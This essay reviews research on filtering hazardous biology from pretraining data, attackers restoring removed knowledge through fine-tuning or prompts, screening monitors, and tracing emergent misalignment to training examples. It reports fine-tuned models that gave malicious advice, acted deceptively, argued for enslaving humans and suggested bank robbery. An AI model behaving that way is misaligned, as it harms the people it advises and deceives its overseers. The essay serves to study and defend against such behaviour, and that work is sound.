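A model can also get information from its prompt, without fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP-Bio papers. The models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

The filter had removed the facts from the models, which did little better than chance when answering from memory. But they could still understand those facts when they read them, and did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract.

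Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the researchers recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. The combination helps against someone who can only write prompts, but someone with the weights can first remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* also describes a use for this weakness. A company that runs its own model could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for users the company trusts. A trusted biosecurity researcher would get full answers, while users without access would talk to a model that had never learned the subject.

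### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they used Claude to write harmful and harmless examples and compared six ways of classifying them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, performed best, but running it over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well.

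Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of examples after filtering. At one filter setting, accuracy on weapons-related WMDP questions fell by what they describe as 33 percent, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

The model scored 33.7 percent without the filter and 30.8 percent with it. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the model's lead over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Measuring knowledge by the lead over chance is reasonable on a multiple-choice test, but someone who saw only the headline figure might imagine a much bigger change than about three questions in a hundred.

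The same calculation gives the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* a 50 percent reduction on multiple choice and an 84 percent reduction in the stricter format. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's questions covered more kinds of weapons and Chen and colleagues say only that their models were of "medium" size. Still, neither experiment began with a model that knew much about the subject. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the lost knowledge, but list both as questions for later work.

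### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filters

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on social media why the company had decided that filtering was the wrong way to prevent misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is attractive because the company needn't worry as much about users who trick a model, or thieves who steal its weights, if the model doesn't know the subject.

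But removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what Anthropic's models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results, and Wei thought an effective one would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on memory. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this didn't give it enough assurance. It preferred classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, because it can update them whenever someone finds a new way around them. Wei left open whether filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses.

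One of the *Deep Ignorance* authors, speaking only for himself, welcomed the statement but thought it had too little detail to settle much. Wei hadn't said whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or something more careful, how much neighboring knowledge was lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks set by experts. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

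He particularly wanted to know what replaced the discarded documents. In his team's work, adding general biology text had made up for most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. If Anthropic deleted text without replacing it, its broad filters may have looked more damaging than they needed to be.

These are fair questions, and companies have rarely answered them. OpenAI's documentation for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions reusing GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* objects that none of the developers who mention such filters describe how much the filters removed or how well they worked. Still, Wei's main finding is not surprising. A model that has read thousands of ordinary biology papers should be able to answer many questions about a related subject, and a filter that leaves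 those papers in can't prevent this.

The two sides were also thinking about different products. Anthropic runs its own models and can screen conversations with a classifier, so a filter that works less well than the classifier isn't worth the effort. The developer of an open-weight model can't screen conversations once the weights are public. For that developer, even a mediocre filter could be worthwhile if it delays an attacker and uses under 1 percent of the training computation.

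### One model for the public and another for biologists

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to keep the filtered science available to specialists. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Nearly all users would get the general version, which might cover biology up to the first year of a doctorate. Specialists who registered in advance would get a version trained further on everything the filter had removed.

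This depends on a developer being able to teach the general model the missing subject, but an attacker with the relevant papers could do the same. Better sample efficiency would make the specialist version cheaper to train, but it would also make the general model less secure if its weights leaked.

Anthropic has since described a way to get both versions from a single training run. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each corpus produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. Its alternative, GRAM, adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology group can learn, and the rest of the network stays frozen. A developer can later delete that group for most users and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible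 versions of the model.

In the experiments, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the corpus, and resisted later fine-tuning about as well. Anthropic measured success by how well the models predicted text instead of by what they could do for a user. It has not used the method in any of its released models. GRAM also needs labels to decide which text goes to which group, so developers still have to identify the dangerous documents.

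It also doesn't answer Wei's worry that dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science. A capable model might use what the filter left in to work out what was removed. Some evidence on this comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who compared filtered and unfiltered protein models at different sizes. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, the figure was 99 percent. The gap between GRAM models with and without their extra neurons also widened with size, up to 5 billion weights.

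So general knowledge filled in part of what was missing, and bigger models didn't catch up. But nobody would expect a model of that size to work out new biology from first principles, which critics fear much more capable models could do. Scientists first discovered all of this knowledge without being taught it, and a model that can do original research might rediscover it.

### Whether search makes filtering redundant

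The discussion of Wei's statement produced a broader argument against filtering. Suppose a filter removed all knowledge of a dangerous subject and harmed nothing else. The model could still search the web, read what it found and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would need a model that declines to use its tools that way or a monitor that catches it when it does, and either one would make the filter unnecessary.

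I find the first half of this convincing and the second half too quick.

The conclusion assumes that the monitor works every time. Real monitors sometimes miss dangerous questions, and an unfiltered model can then answer from memory. A filtered model has to look the answer up, so the developer can also check the search query and the retrieved pages. To use invented numbers, if the first check misses one dangerous request in 100 and the second independently misses one in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past both. In practice the two checks would often fail on the same requests, but a second check is usually still worth having.

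Filtering needn't make a model worse at refusing, because the model may still recognize a dangerous document that a user pastes in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the filtered models could still reliably tell which text belonged to the filtered subject. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse questions about the subject even though the model knows little about it.

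The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, where the user controls the prompt, the tools and any monitor. *Deep Ignorance* counters that someone who can find dangerous documents could also read them without the model, so the model adds little. That is true of a model that only repeats a passage, but less true of one that can explain the passage to a beginner, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed.

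### How much a model can learn from what it has just read

The test with the abstracts is weak evidence about this more worrying kind of help. The researchers asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could do well by finding the right sentence in it, even if the model had never learned the subject.

*CL-bench* (2026) is a harder test of learning from the prompt. Its 1,899 tasks are based on material that models shouldn't have seen in pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, this material includes fictional legal systems, invented games and new financial instruments, and the model has to reason with it rather than just look something up. In February 2026 the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks.

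That result is less reassuring for filters than it sounds, because the scoring is strict. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist, and the checklists average almost 17 items. A model that met each item 92 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Someone looking for help might be satisfied with an answer that was 92 percent right, although in laboratory work the remaining errors could ruin the result. The score is also ten months old, and newer models probably score higher.

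The closest things to a model with an entire field missing are the models in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which were trained only on English text from before 1931. The largest has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers showed the models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

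The old-fashioned models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Larger models solved more problems, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The best answer came from a model given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model had apparently learned that decoding reverses encoding, but it was still far from being able to program.

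The gap probably overstates how much a filter can achieve. These models had missed almost a century of mathematics, science and ordinary life as well as programming, and errors in the scanned books slowed their learning. They also saw only a handful of examples rather than a programming course. Even so, Levine and colleagues found that the largest model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite a classifier meant to catch anything written after 1930.

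Filtering biological-weapons knowledge out of a model still leaves it well placed to learn what was removed. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filters barely affected ordinary biology scores, which makes them acceptable to scientists. It also means that a filtered model reading a paper on the removed subject already understands most of the words. The model is more like a biology graduate starting in a new laboratory than someone from 1930 looking at a computer program. To make the paper useless to the model, a developer would have to remove the background knowledge too, which would cause the loss of useful science that put Anthropic off.

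Researchers could measure how much protection remains. They could give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model several textbook chapters instead of an abstract, then set problems whose answers don't appear in the text. If the filtered model still did much worse, the filter would be useful even against a user who has the relevant texts. If the two did equally well, the filter would protect only against people who don't know what to look up. Researchers would need to repeat the test with each generation of models, because a model that learns more from each page needs fewer pages to catch up, and one that remembers what it reads between sessions would have to catch up only once.

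## When a filter misses some of the examples

A model can also learn a filtered subject during pretraining, from text that the filter failed to remove.

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 10 billion, concern the forget domain. A filter with 99 percent recall leaves 100 million of them. That is too few for a model that needs a billion tokens to learn the subject, but enough for a model ten times as sample-efficient, which needs only 100 million.

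This is the earlier condition on a filter's recall *r*, with sample efficiency written in. Suppose the corpus has *D* tokens, a share *f* of them on the forget domain, and an ordinary model needs *k* of those to learn the subject. Against a model *g* times as sample-efficient, the filter works only if

(1 − *r*) × *f* × *D* < *k* / *g*

In the example, the required recall rises from 90 percent to 99 after a tenfold gain and to 99.9 after a hundredfold one. Recall that high is hard to reach. *Beyond Data Filtering* puts the recall of a biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* at 98 percent, and more than half of what that filter flagged was harmless.

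A bigger corpus has the same effect as a better learner if *k* stays the same. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that the number of documents needed to plant a behavior in a model stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. *Beyond Data Filtering* concludes that larger models need more accurate classifiers. A planted behavior is a special case, though, because someone wrote the documents for that purpose, whereas knowledge of virology comes from thousands of texts that each teach a little.

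Real models have no sharp threshold like *k*, so researchers have to measure the effect of missed examples by training models on imperfectly filtered text and testing them.

### Removing medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous abilities, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show those.

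The researchers filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents because medical text turns up nearly everywhere. Their classifier found medical tokens in about 77 percent of the documents in their corpus. A document filter flagged only 18 percent of the documents, and about half the tokens in those weren't medical. So it removed a lot of non-medical text and still missed medical remarks scattered through other documents. A model can learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

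Labeling individual tokens by hand would take too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable theme, such as references to health. They took about 16,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 model, had Claude describe each one and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The software then added neighboring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this until there were no more to add. This way it could label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word.

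Running Gemma over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier, with 224 million weights, on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. The classifier reads each passage in both directions, since a later word may show whether "virus" means an illness or a computer program. Its labels differed from Gemma's on about 11 percent of tokens.

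There were two ways to use the result. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't train to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the original token. Masking keeps the sentences intact, but the model might learn something about medicine from reading them.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict this text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

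The two figures are closer when expressed as differences in model size. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so training computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 80 times smaller, trained on about 80 times less text, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model five or six times smaller.

The measure also favors token filtering, because a model never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities regardless of what else it has learned about medicine. Multiple-choice questions are a fairer test. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering reduced the largest models' scores to about chance. Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

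The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained on filtered documents mentioned food poisoning and undercooked meat, which are at least related to the real cause. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The paper reports in one place that token filtering cut correct answers tenfold, and in another that it cut them up to twentyfold.

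This is better than the leakage formula would predict. If the classifier erred equally in both directions, about a tenth of the medical tokens got through. If those tokens had been as informative as average medical text, the model would have had the equivalent of a tenth of the usual medical training data, and it's hard to see how it could have ended up so far behind. The tokens that got through were probably less informative, and some may have been harmless words that Gemma had mislabeled. The formula treats all tokens as equally informative, so it can overstate the danger from a filter that misses only borderline material.

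Removal also made refusals easier to teach, which helps if a model still learns some of what the filter targets. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. But small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might find it hard to make a model answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

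### How much wrong labels matter

To test the effect of bad labels, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their classifier's decisions in both directions. Flipping 5 percent, for instance, raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. As errors increased, each further increase did less damage. This pattern would be expected if even a small amount of leaked text has a large effect.

In another experiment, they trained models on unfiltered text at first and switched the filter on later, which in effect lowered its recall. Waiting until 40 percent of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, by the same measure of compute slowdown. Filtering only the last stage of pretraining, where the best text tends to go, is therefore unlikely to do much.

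Their remedy for a poor classifier is to remove more text, which relies on a large model's ability to learn the other subjects from whatever remains. A model that needs fewer examples of the forget domain also needs fewer examples of everything else, so greater sample efficiency lets the developer filter more aggressively. But in their experiments, heavier filtering also made models worse at non-medical text, and this trade-off improved only with scale.

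Good labels may take less work to get than expected. When Rathi and Radford trained the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are much easier to get, it did only slightly worse. A token classifier trained on a weak model's labels was also more accurate than the weak model, though a document classifier trained the same way was less accurate.

A harder problem is that the labeling models were far more capable than the models being trained, and the developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. This may not matter for obvious cases, since recognizing a virology paper takes less skill than writing one, but it could for a document whose danger only an expert would notice.

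### Do bigger models make leaks worse?

Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from both token and document filtering grew with model size, so by this measure filters worked better on larger models. One might expect the opposite, because larger models generally learn more from each example, and the larger models in this study also trained on more text, including more leaked text. But larger filtered models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to relearn medicine.

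The second result comes from a comparison with RMU, an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal activity on the forbidden subject. RMU looked very effective at first, with the model's loss on medical text about three times that of the model trained with token removal. But when both models were fine-tuned on medical papers, the unlearned model recovered most of its knowledge within a few steps. At the largest size, matching the unfiltered model took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew.

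The two findings about scale can both be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model trains on a billion tokens and needs 5 percent as much, or 50 million, to relearn a subject. A larger one trains on 30 billion and needs 1 percent, or 300 million. The share has fallen fivefold, but an attacker has to collect six times as much text, so a falling share doesn't mean an easier attack.

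A test with a fixed amount of text supports the same conclusion. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained filtered models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on about half a million tokens from each forbidden subject. The larger models recovered less of what they were missing, though a determined attacker would use more text. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly due to the test's design, because half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of what a larger model would have seen without filtering.

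The phrase "more effective with scale" also needs careful reading. Both papers measure how far a filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one of the same size, which itself improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that their bigger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. For someone worried about biological weapons, what a model can do matters more than how far it lags behind an unfiltered version.

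Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap grows. A small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning English, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned English, so more of its improvement has to come from learning virology, and the filter has removed most of the virology text.

These experiments don't settle what happens when the training method improves, because they changed the size of the model and the corpus together while the method stayed much the same. The 100-million-token contest, by contrast, raises *g* directly. A useful experiment would train the contest's baseline and its record-holder on the same imperfectly filtered corpus and test whether the record-holder learns more of the subject the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend might reverse for sufficiently capable models.

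### Confining a subject to part of the network

Gradient routing is meant to control where in the network a model stores what it learns, since a filter will miss some text. Training software normally computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight. With gradient routing, a developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain (the subject to be removed) and blocks labeled examples of that subject from changing anything else. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

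In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to forget. In each layer of a model with 64 million weights, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units for Spanish. They then hid the labels on some of the Spanish text, so that this text could change any of the model's weights, as text that a filter misses does.

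When the researchers hid the labels on 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the model still forgot nearly all its Spanish once the reserved part was deleted. It then did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed those 144 million tokens, the model would have learned from all of them. Labels that caught only 80 percent of the Spanish were therefore as effective as a filter that caught about 99.87 percent.

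The explanation is an effect called absorption. Training on labeled Spanish text first makes the reserved weights good at predicting Spanish. When the model later trains on an unlabeled Spanish story, those weights already contribute most to predicting it, so training mostly adjusts them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients with all the blocks switched off. Spanish text still changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than the rest of the network. Leakage was also lower in larger models, although even the largest model was tiny.

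Spanish is easy to separate from English because hardly any Spanish sentence could pass for it, but biology is harder to separate from neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. Their method removed more of that knowledge than a filter that discarded all the biology articles, and more than a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. When they fine-tuned the models on biology, however, their model and the strictly filtered one both took 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model. So the method helped with biology that leaked through during pretraining, but protected no better than strict filtering against someone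 who supplies the missing text.

GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable group of neurons. The rest of the network is less strictly frozen than Anthropic's summary suggests, since sensitive text still changed the general weights about half the time in the experiments on real data. Letting the general weights learn from some of the virology text makes the model better overall but leaves a little more virology knowledge behind after deletion. GRAM also occasionally switches on a random group during general training so that the model works with any combination of groups.

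Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing. They scored each model by how far through training an unfiltered model was when it performed equally well, so a lower score on a forbidden subject means better removal. A model trained with a filter that let through all the unlabeled text scored 0.85, so it performed on the forbidden subjects about as well as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training. GRAM scored 0.60. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than the filtered model, 0.96 against 0.99.

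That's much better than a very bad filter with 50 percent recall. The model still knows some of what the filter was meant to remove, although some of the 0.60 comes just from knowing how scientific English works.

The result may not carry over to real labeling errors. Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, so the unlabeled virology papers looked just like the labeled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss a paper in another language, a badly scanned page or a forum post that avoids the usual vocabulary. Absorption depends on new text resembling what the reserved neurons have already learned, and these documents resemble it least. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

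GRAM also has a security drawback. Unlike a filtered model, the full GRAM model contains all the dangerous knowledge until someone deletes the sensitive neurons, so anyone who steals the model before then gets that knowledge. The method could still suit an open-weight release if the developer deletes those neurons first.

### When it pays to keep the bad text

Developers filter for quality as well as safety. Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web, is full of spam, menus and broken pages, and one well-known filtered version keeps only about 1 percent of it. If developers start keeping the rest, safety filters will have far more text to search.

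*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that, with enough computation, keeping all the data is better than filtering it. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, some of them very strictly filtered. They trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, often with many passes over the same text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best on the unfiltered sample.

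A developer who can train a model on only part of the web should use the best part. But repeated passes over that part soon stop helping, and even mediocre text contains something new, so the result matters most to developers who are short of data.

Filtering the whole web for quality will remain useful for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would give better results than training on a filtered subset only at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion carefully selected tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on the same number chosen at random. But unfiltered data could become the better choice much sooner for someone with a small corpus and plenty of chips.

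This is only indirectly an argument against safety filters. Mohri and colleagues judge a corpus mainly by how well a model trained on it predicts general text. Removing a few thousand papers on dangerous pathogens would barely affect those predictions, and a safety filter is meant to make the model worse at the subject it removes. A developer could stop filtering for quality and still filter for safety.

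However, safety filtering would be harder. The strictest quality filter in the experiments kept 2.1 percent of the sample, so dropping that filter would make the corpus about 48 times larger. If the forget domain made up the same share of the larger corpus, a developer who previously needed 99 percent recall would need 99.98 percent. The share would probably be lower, since spam rarely covers virology. But the added text would include many more languages and much messier pages, where a classifier trained on clean English papers is likely to miss more.

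Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, and the larger models, given enough training, predicted normal text better as a result. Their explanation is that a shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris". A filter that deletes the key sentences of a dangerous paper may likewise leave behind the names of the materials and equipment. Nobody could follow a recipe with its words shuffled, but a model that learns a lot from each page might still learn which ingredients go together.

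## Finding the training examples behind a misaligned model

Developers filter the data before training, when nobody knows how the model will turn out. Attribution comes after the model has done something bad, when someone wants to know which examples to remove before training it again.

Researchers have tested this mostly on emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. This is a demanding test because the broader harmful behavior doesn't occur in the training data, so searching the data for it would turn up nothing.

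### Bad code and worse advice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes nobody had asked for. Afterward the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued for enslaving humans in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The first model therefore seems to have picked up something about the intent behind the answers.

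Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from 6,000 wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with under half a percent after training on good advice.

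Wang and colleagues also diluted the bad examples with good ones, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. At 5 percent, the model's answers still looked fine, but a feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters was already more active. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. If so, the 6,000 examples mostly bring out a character the model has already learned. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misaligned GPT-4o back to normal.

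### How an influence function works

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks in 2017. The formula starts from a small change in how much one training example counts.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize *L*(θ), the average loss over *n* examples. Suppose one example, *z*, gets a small extra weight ε. Training then minimizes

*L*(θ) + ε × *ℓ*(*z*, θ)

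where *ℓ*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z* alone. The effect on behavior follows in three steps.

1. The gradient of the example, ∇*ℓ*(*z*), is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest. The extra weight pushes the model's weights the opposite way.
2. As the weights move, the average loss on the other examples starts to rise, which limits how far they go. The loss rises steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives, records this curvature. For a tiny ε, the weights settle after moving by −ε × *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian allows a large movement where the rest of the data barely constrains the weights and a small one where it constrains them tightly.
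3. The gradient of the behavior, ∇*f*, converts that movement into a change in *f*, a number that stands for the behavior. It could be the log probability that the model gives to a set of harmful answers.

Putting these together gives

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*)

Removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*, which cancels *z*'s share of the average. The predicted change in behavior is therefore −1/*n* times the influence.

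The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have 34 million in total.

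Some later methods drop the Hessian and compare only gradients. An example gets a high score if training on it would push the weights in a similar direction to training on the bad behavior. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradients from only the last four blocks of a small model and processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

On the original code examples, 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure, the method compared each example's gradient with those of the misaligned model's harmful answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 60 percent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 percent of the time for a Mistral model, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the gradients connect insecure code with bad behavior in general, but only weakly in the Qwen model.

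### Removing one point out of five

The formula is exact only for an infinitely small change in an example's weight. An ordinary average shows how large the error can be when someone deletes an example.

Removing one number, *x*, from a set of *n* numbers with mean *m* shifts the mean by exactly (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). The influence function applies here because the mean minimizes the average squared distance to the numbers. It gives an estimated shift of (*m* − *x*)/*n*, which is smaller than the true shift by a fraction of 1/*n*. With a million numbers the error is one part in a million, but with five it is 20 percent. For example, if five journeys to work take 10, 12, 14, 16 and 48 minutes, the mean is 20. Leaving out the 48-minute journey lowers the mean to 13, a drop of 7 minutes, but the influence function's estimate is 5.6.

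Removing a large share of a dataset at once causes this error even when the dataset is big. When *k* of *n* numbers are removed together, the sum of their individual estimates is too small by a fraction *k*/*n*. Deleting a fifth of a dataset of 6,000 therefore produces the same 20 percent error as deleting one number out of five. Most of the experiments below delete between 10 and 50 percent of the data.

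With a plain average, every estimate is too small by the same proportion, so the examples stay in the right order. With a fitted line, the proportion varies between points, so the order can be wrong. The real effect of deleting a point is the estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the point's leverage, a measure of how unusual its position is. A point with a leverage of 0.5 has twice the estimated effect. The leverages add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so in a very small dataset some have to be high. The estimates are then least accurate for the unusual examples that an auditor would most want to find.

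Neural networks have further problems. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, and in practice it usually stops before then.

### Just train it again

With only twenty examples, an auditor doesn't need the approximation. The auditor can train on all twenty, then train twenty more times, leaving out a different example each time. An auditor who suspects the fine-tuning data only has to repeat the fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes leave-one-out retraining as needing a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models, which is fair for datasets of the usual size.

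Results will vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) ran each of its filtering experiments 12 times, with four random starting points and three orderings of the data. At 12 runs per version, an audit of twenty examples takes 252 runs, which one machine can finish in under a day if each run lasts five minutes. A small dataset can still require a long run, however. The model that learned from one problem about a sail wrote over a million solutions to it during training.

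Leave-one-out retraining is less reliable when examples act in combination. If either of two examples would be enough to cause a bad habit, removing one leaves the habit in place, so neither appears responsible. If one example introduces a code word and another shows how to respond to it, removing either one eliminates the behavior, so each appears responsible for all of it. Influence functions have the same weakness because they are usually used to estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members.

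The remedy is to train on more combinations of examples. Five examples have only 32 possible subsets, so an auditor could try every one. Twenty have more than a million subsets but only 190 pairs, so the auditor could try every pair and a random sample of larger subsets, which would reveal many of the remaining interactions. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, average what an example adds over every order in which the examples could be added. If two interchangeable examples were responsible for the misalignment, each would get half the blame. This calculation is practical for ten examples but infeasible for a million.

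### Picking out the bad examples among good ones

Most fine-tuning datasets are much larger than twenty examples, so researchers usually rank the examples by score, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain once to see whether the behavior changes.

Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves were offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the model's answers substantially less "evil", as graded by another model. Training on just the most influential examples in the code dataset gave an "evil" score about ten times as high as training on the whole dataset, which scored only about 1 out of 100.

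Concept Influence replaces one term in the influence formula, the gradient of the behavior. The usual approach computes this gradient from a sample answer, so the results can reflect that answer's incidental wording. For example, one sample answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and the ordinary influence function linked it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence instead uses the gradient of a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find this direction by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. With the "evil" vector, the top results were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

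Persona vectors can also screen data without any gradients. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a score in 2025 called the projection difference. For each prompt in the dataset, the model writes its own answer, and the score is

*v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)]

where *v* is the persona vector and *a* is the internal activity that an answer produces. A high score means that the training answer is more evil, in this sense, than what the model would have written anyway. Kowal and colleagues show that this is roughly what remains of the influence formula after some drastic simplifications, such as pretending that the loss curves equally in every direction. A still cheaper version scores only the training answer.

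On 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and the fastest version took 57. The two faster methods need only the original model, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it. They are less reliable when the data has little obvious connection to the trait. For the math mistakes, for example, the fastest version sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

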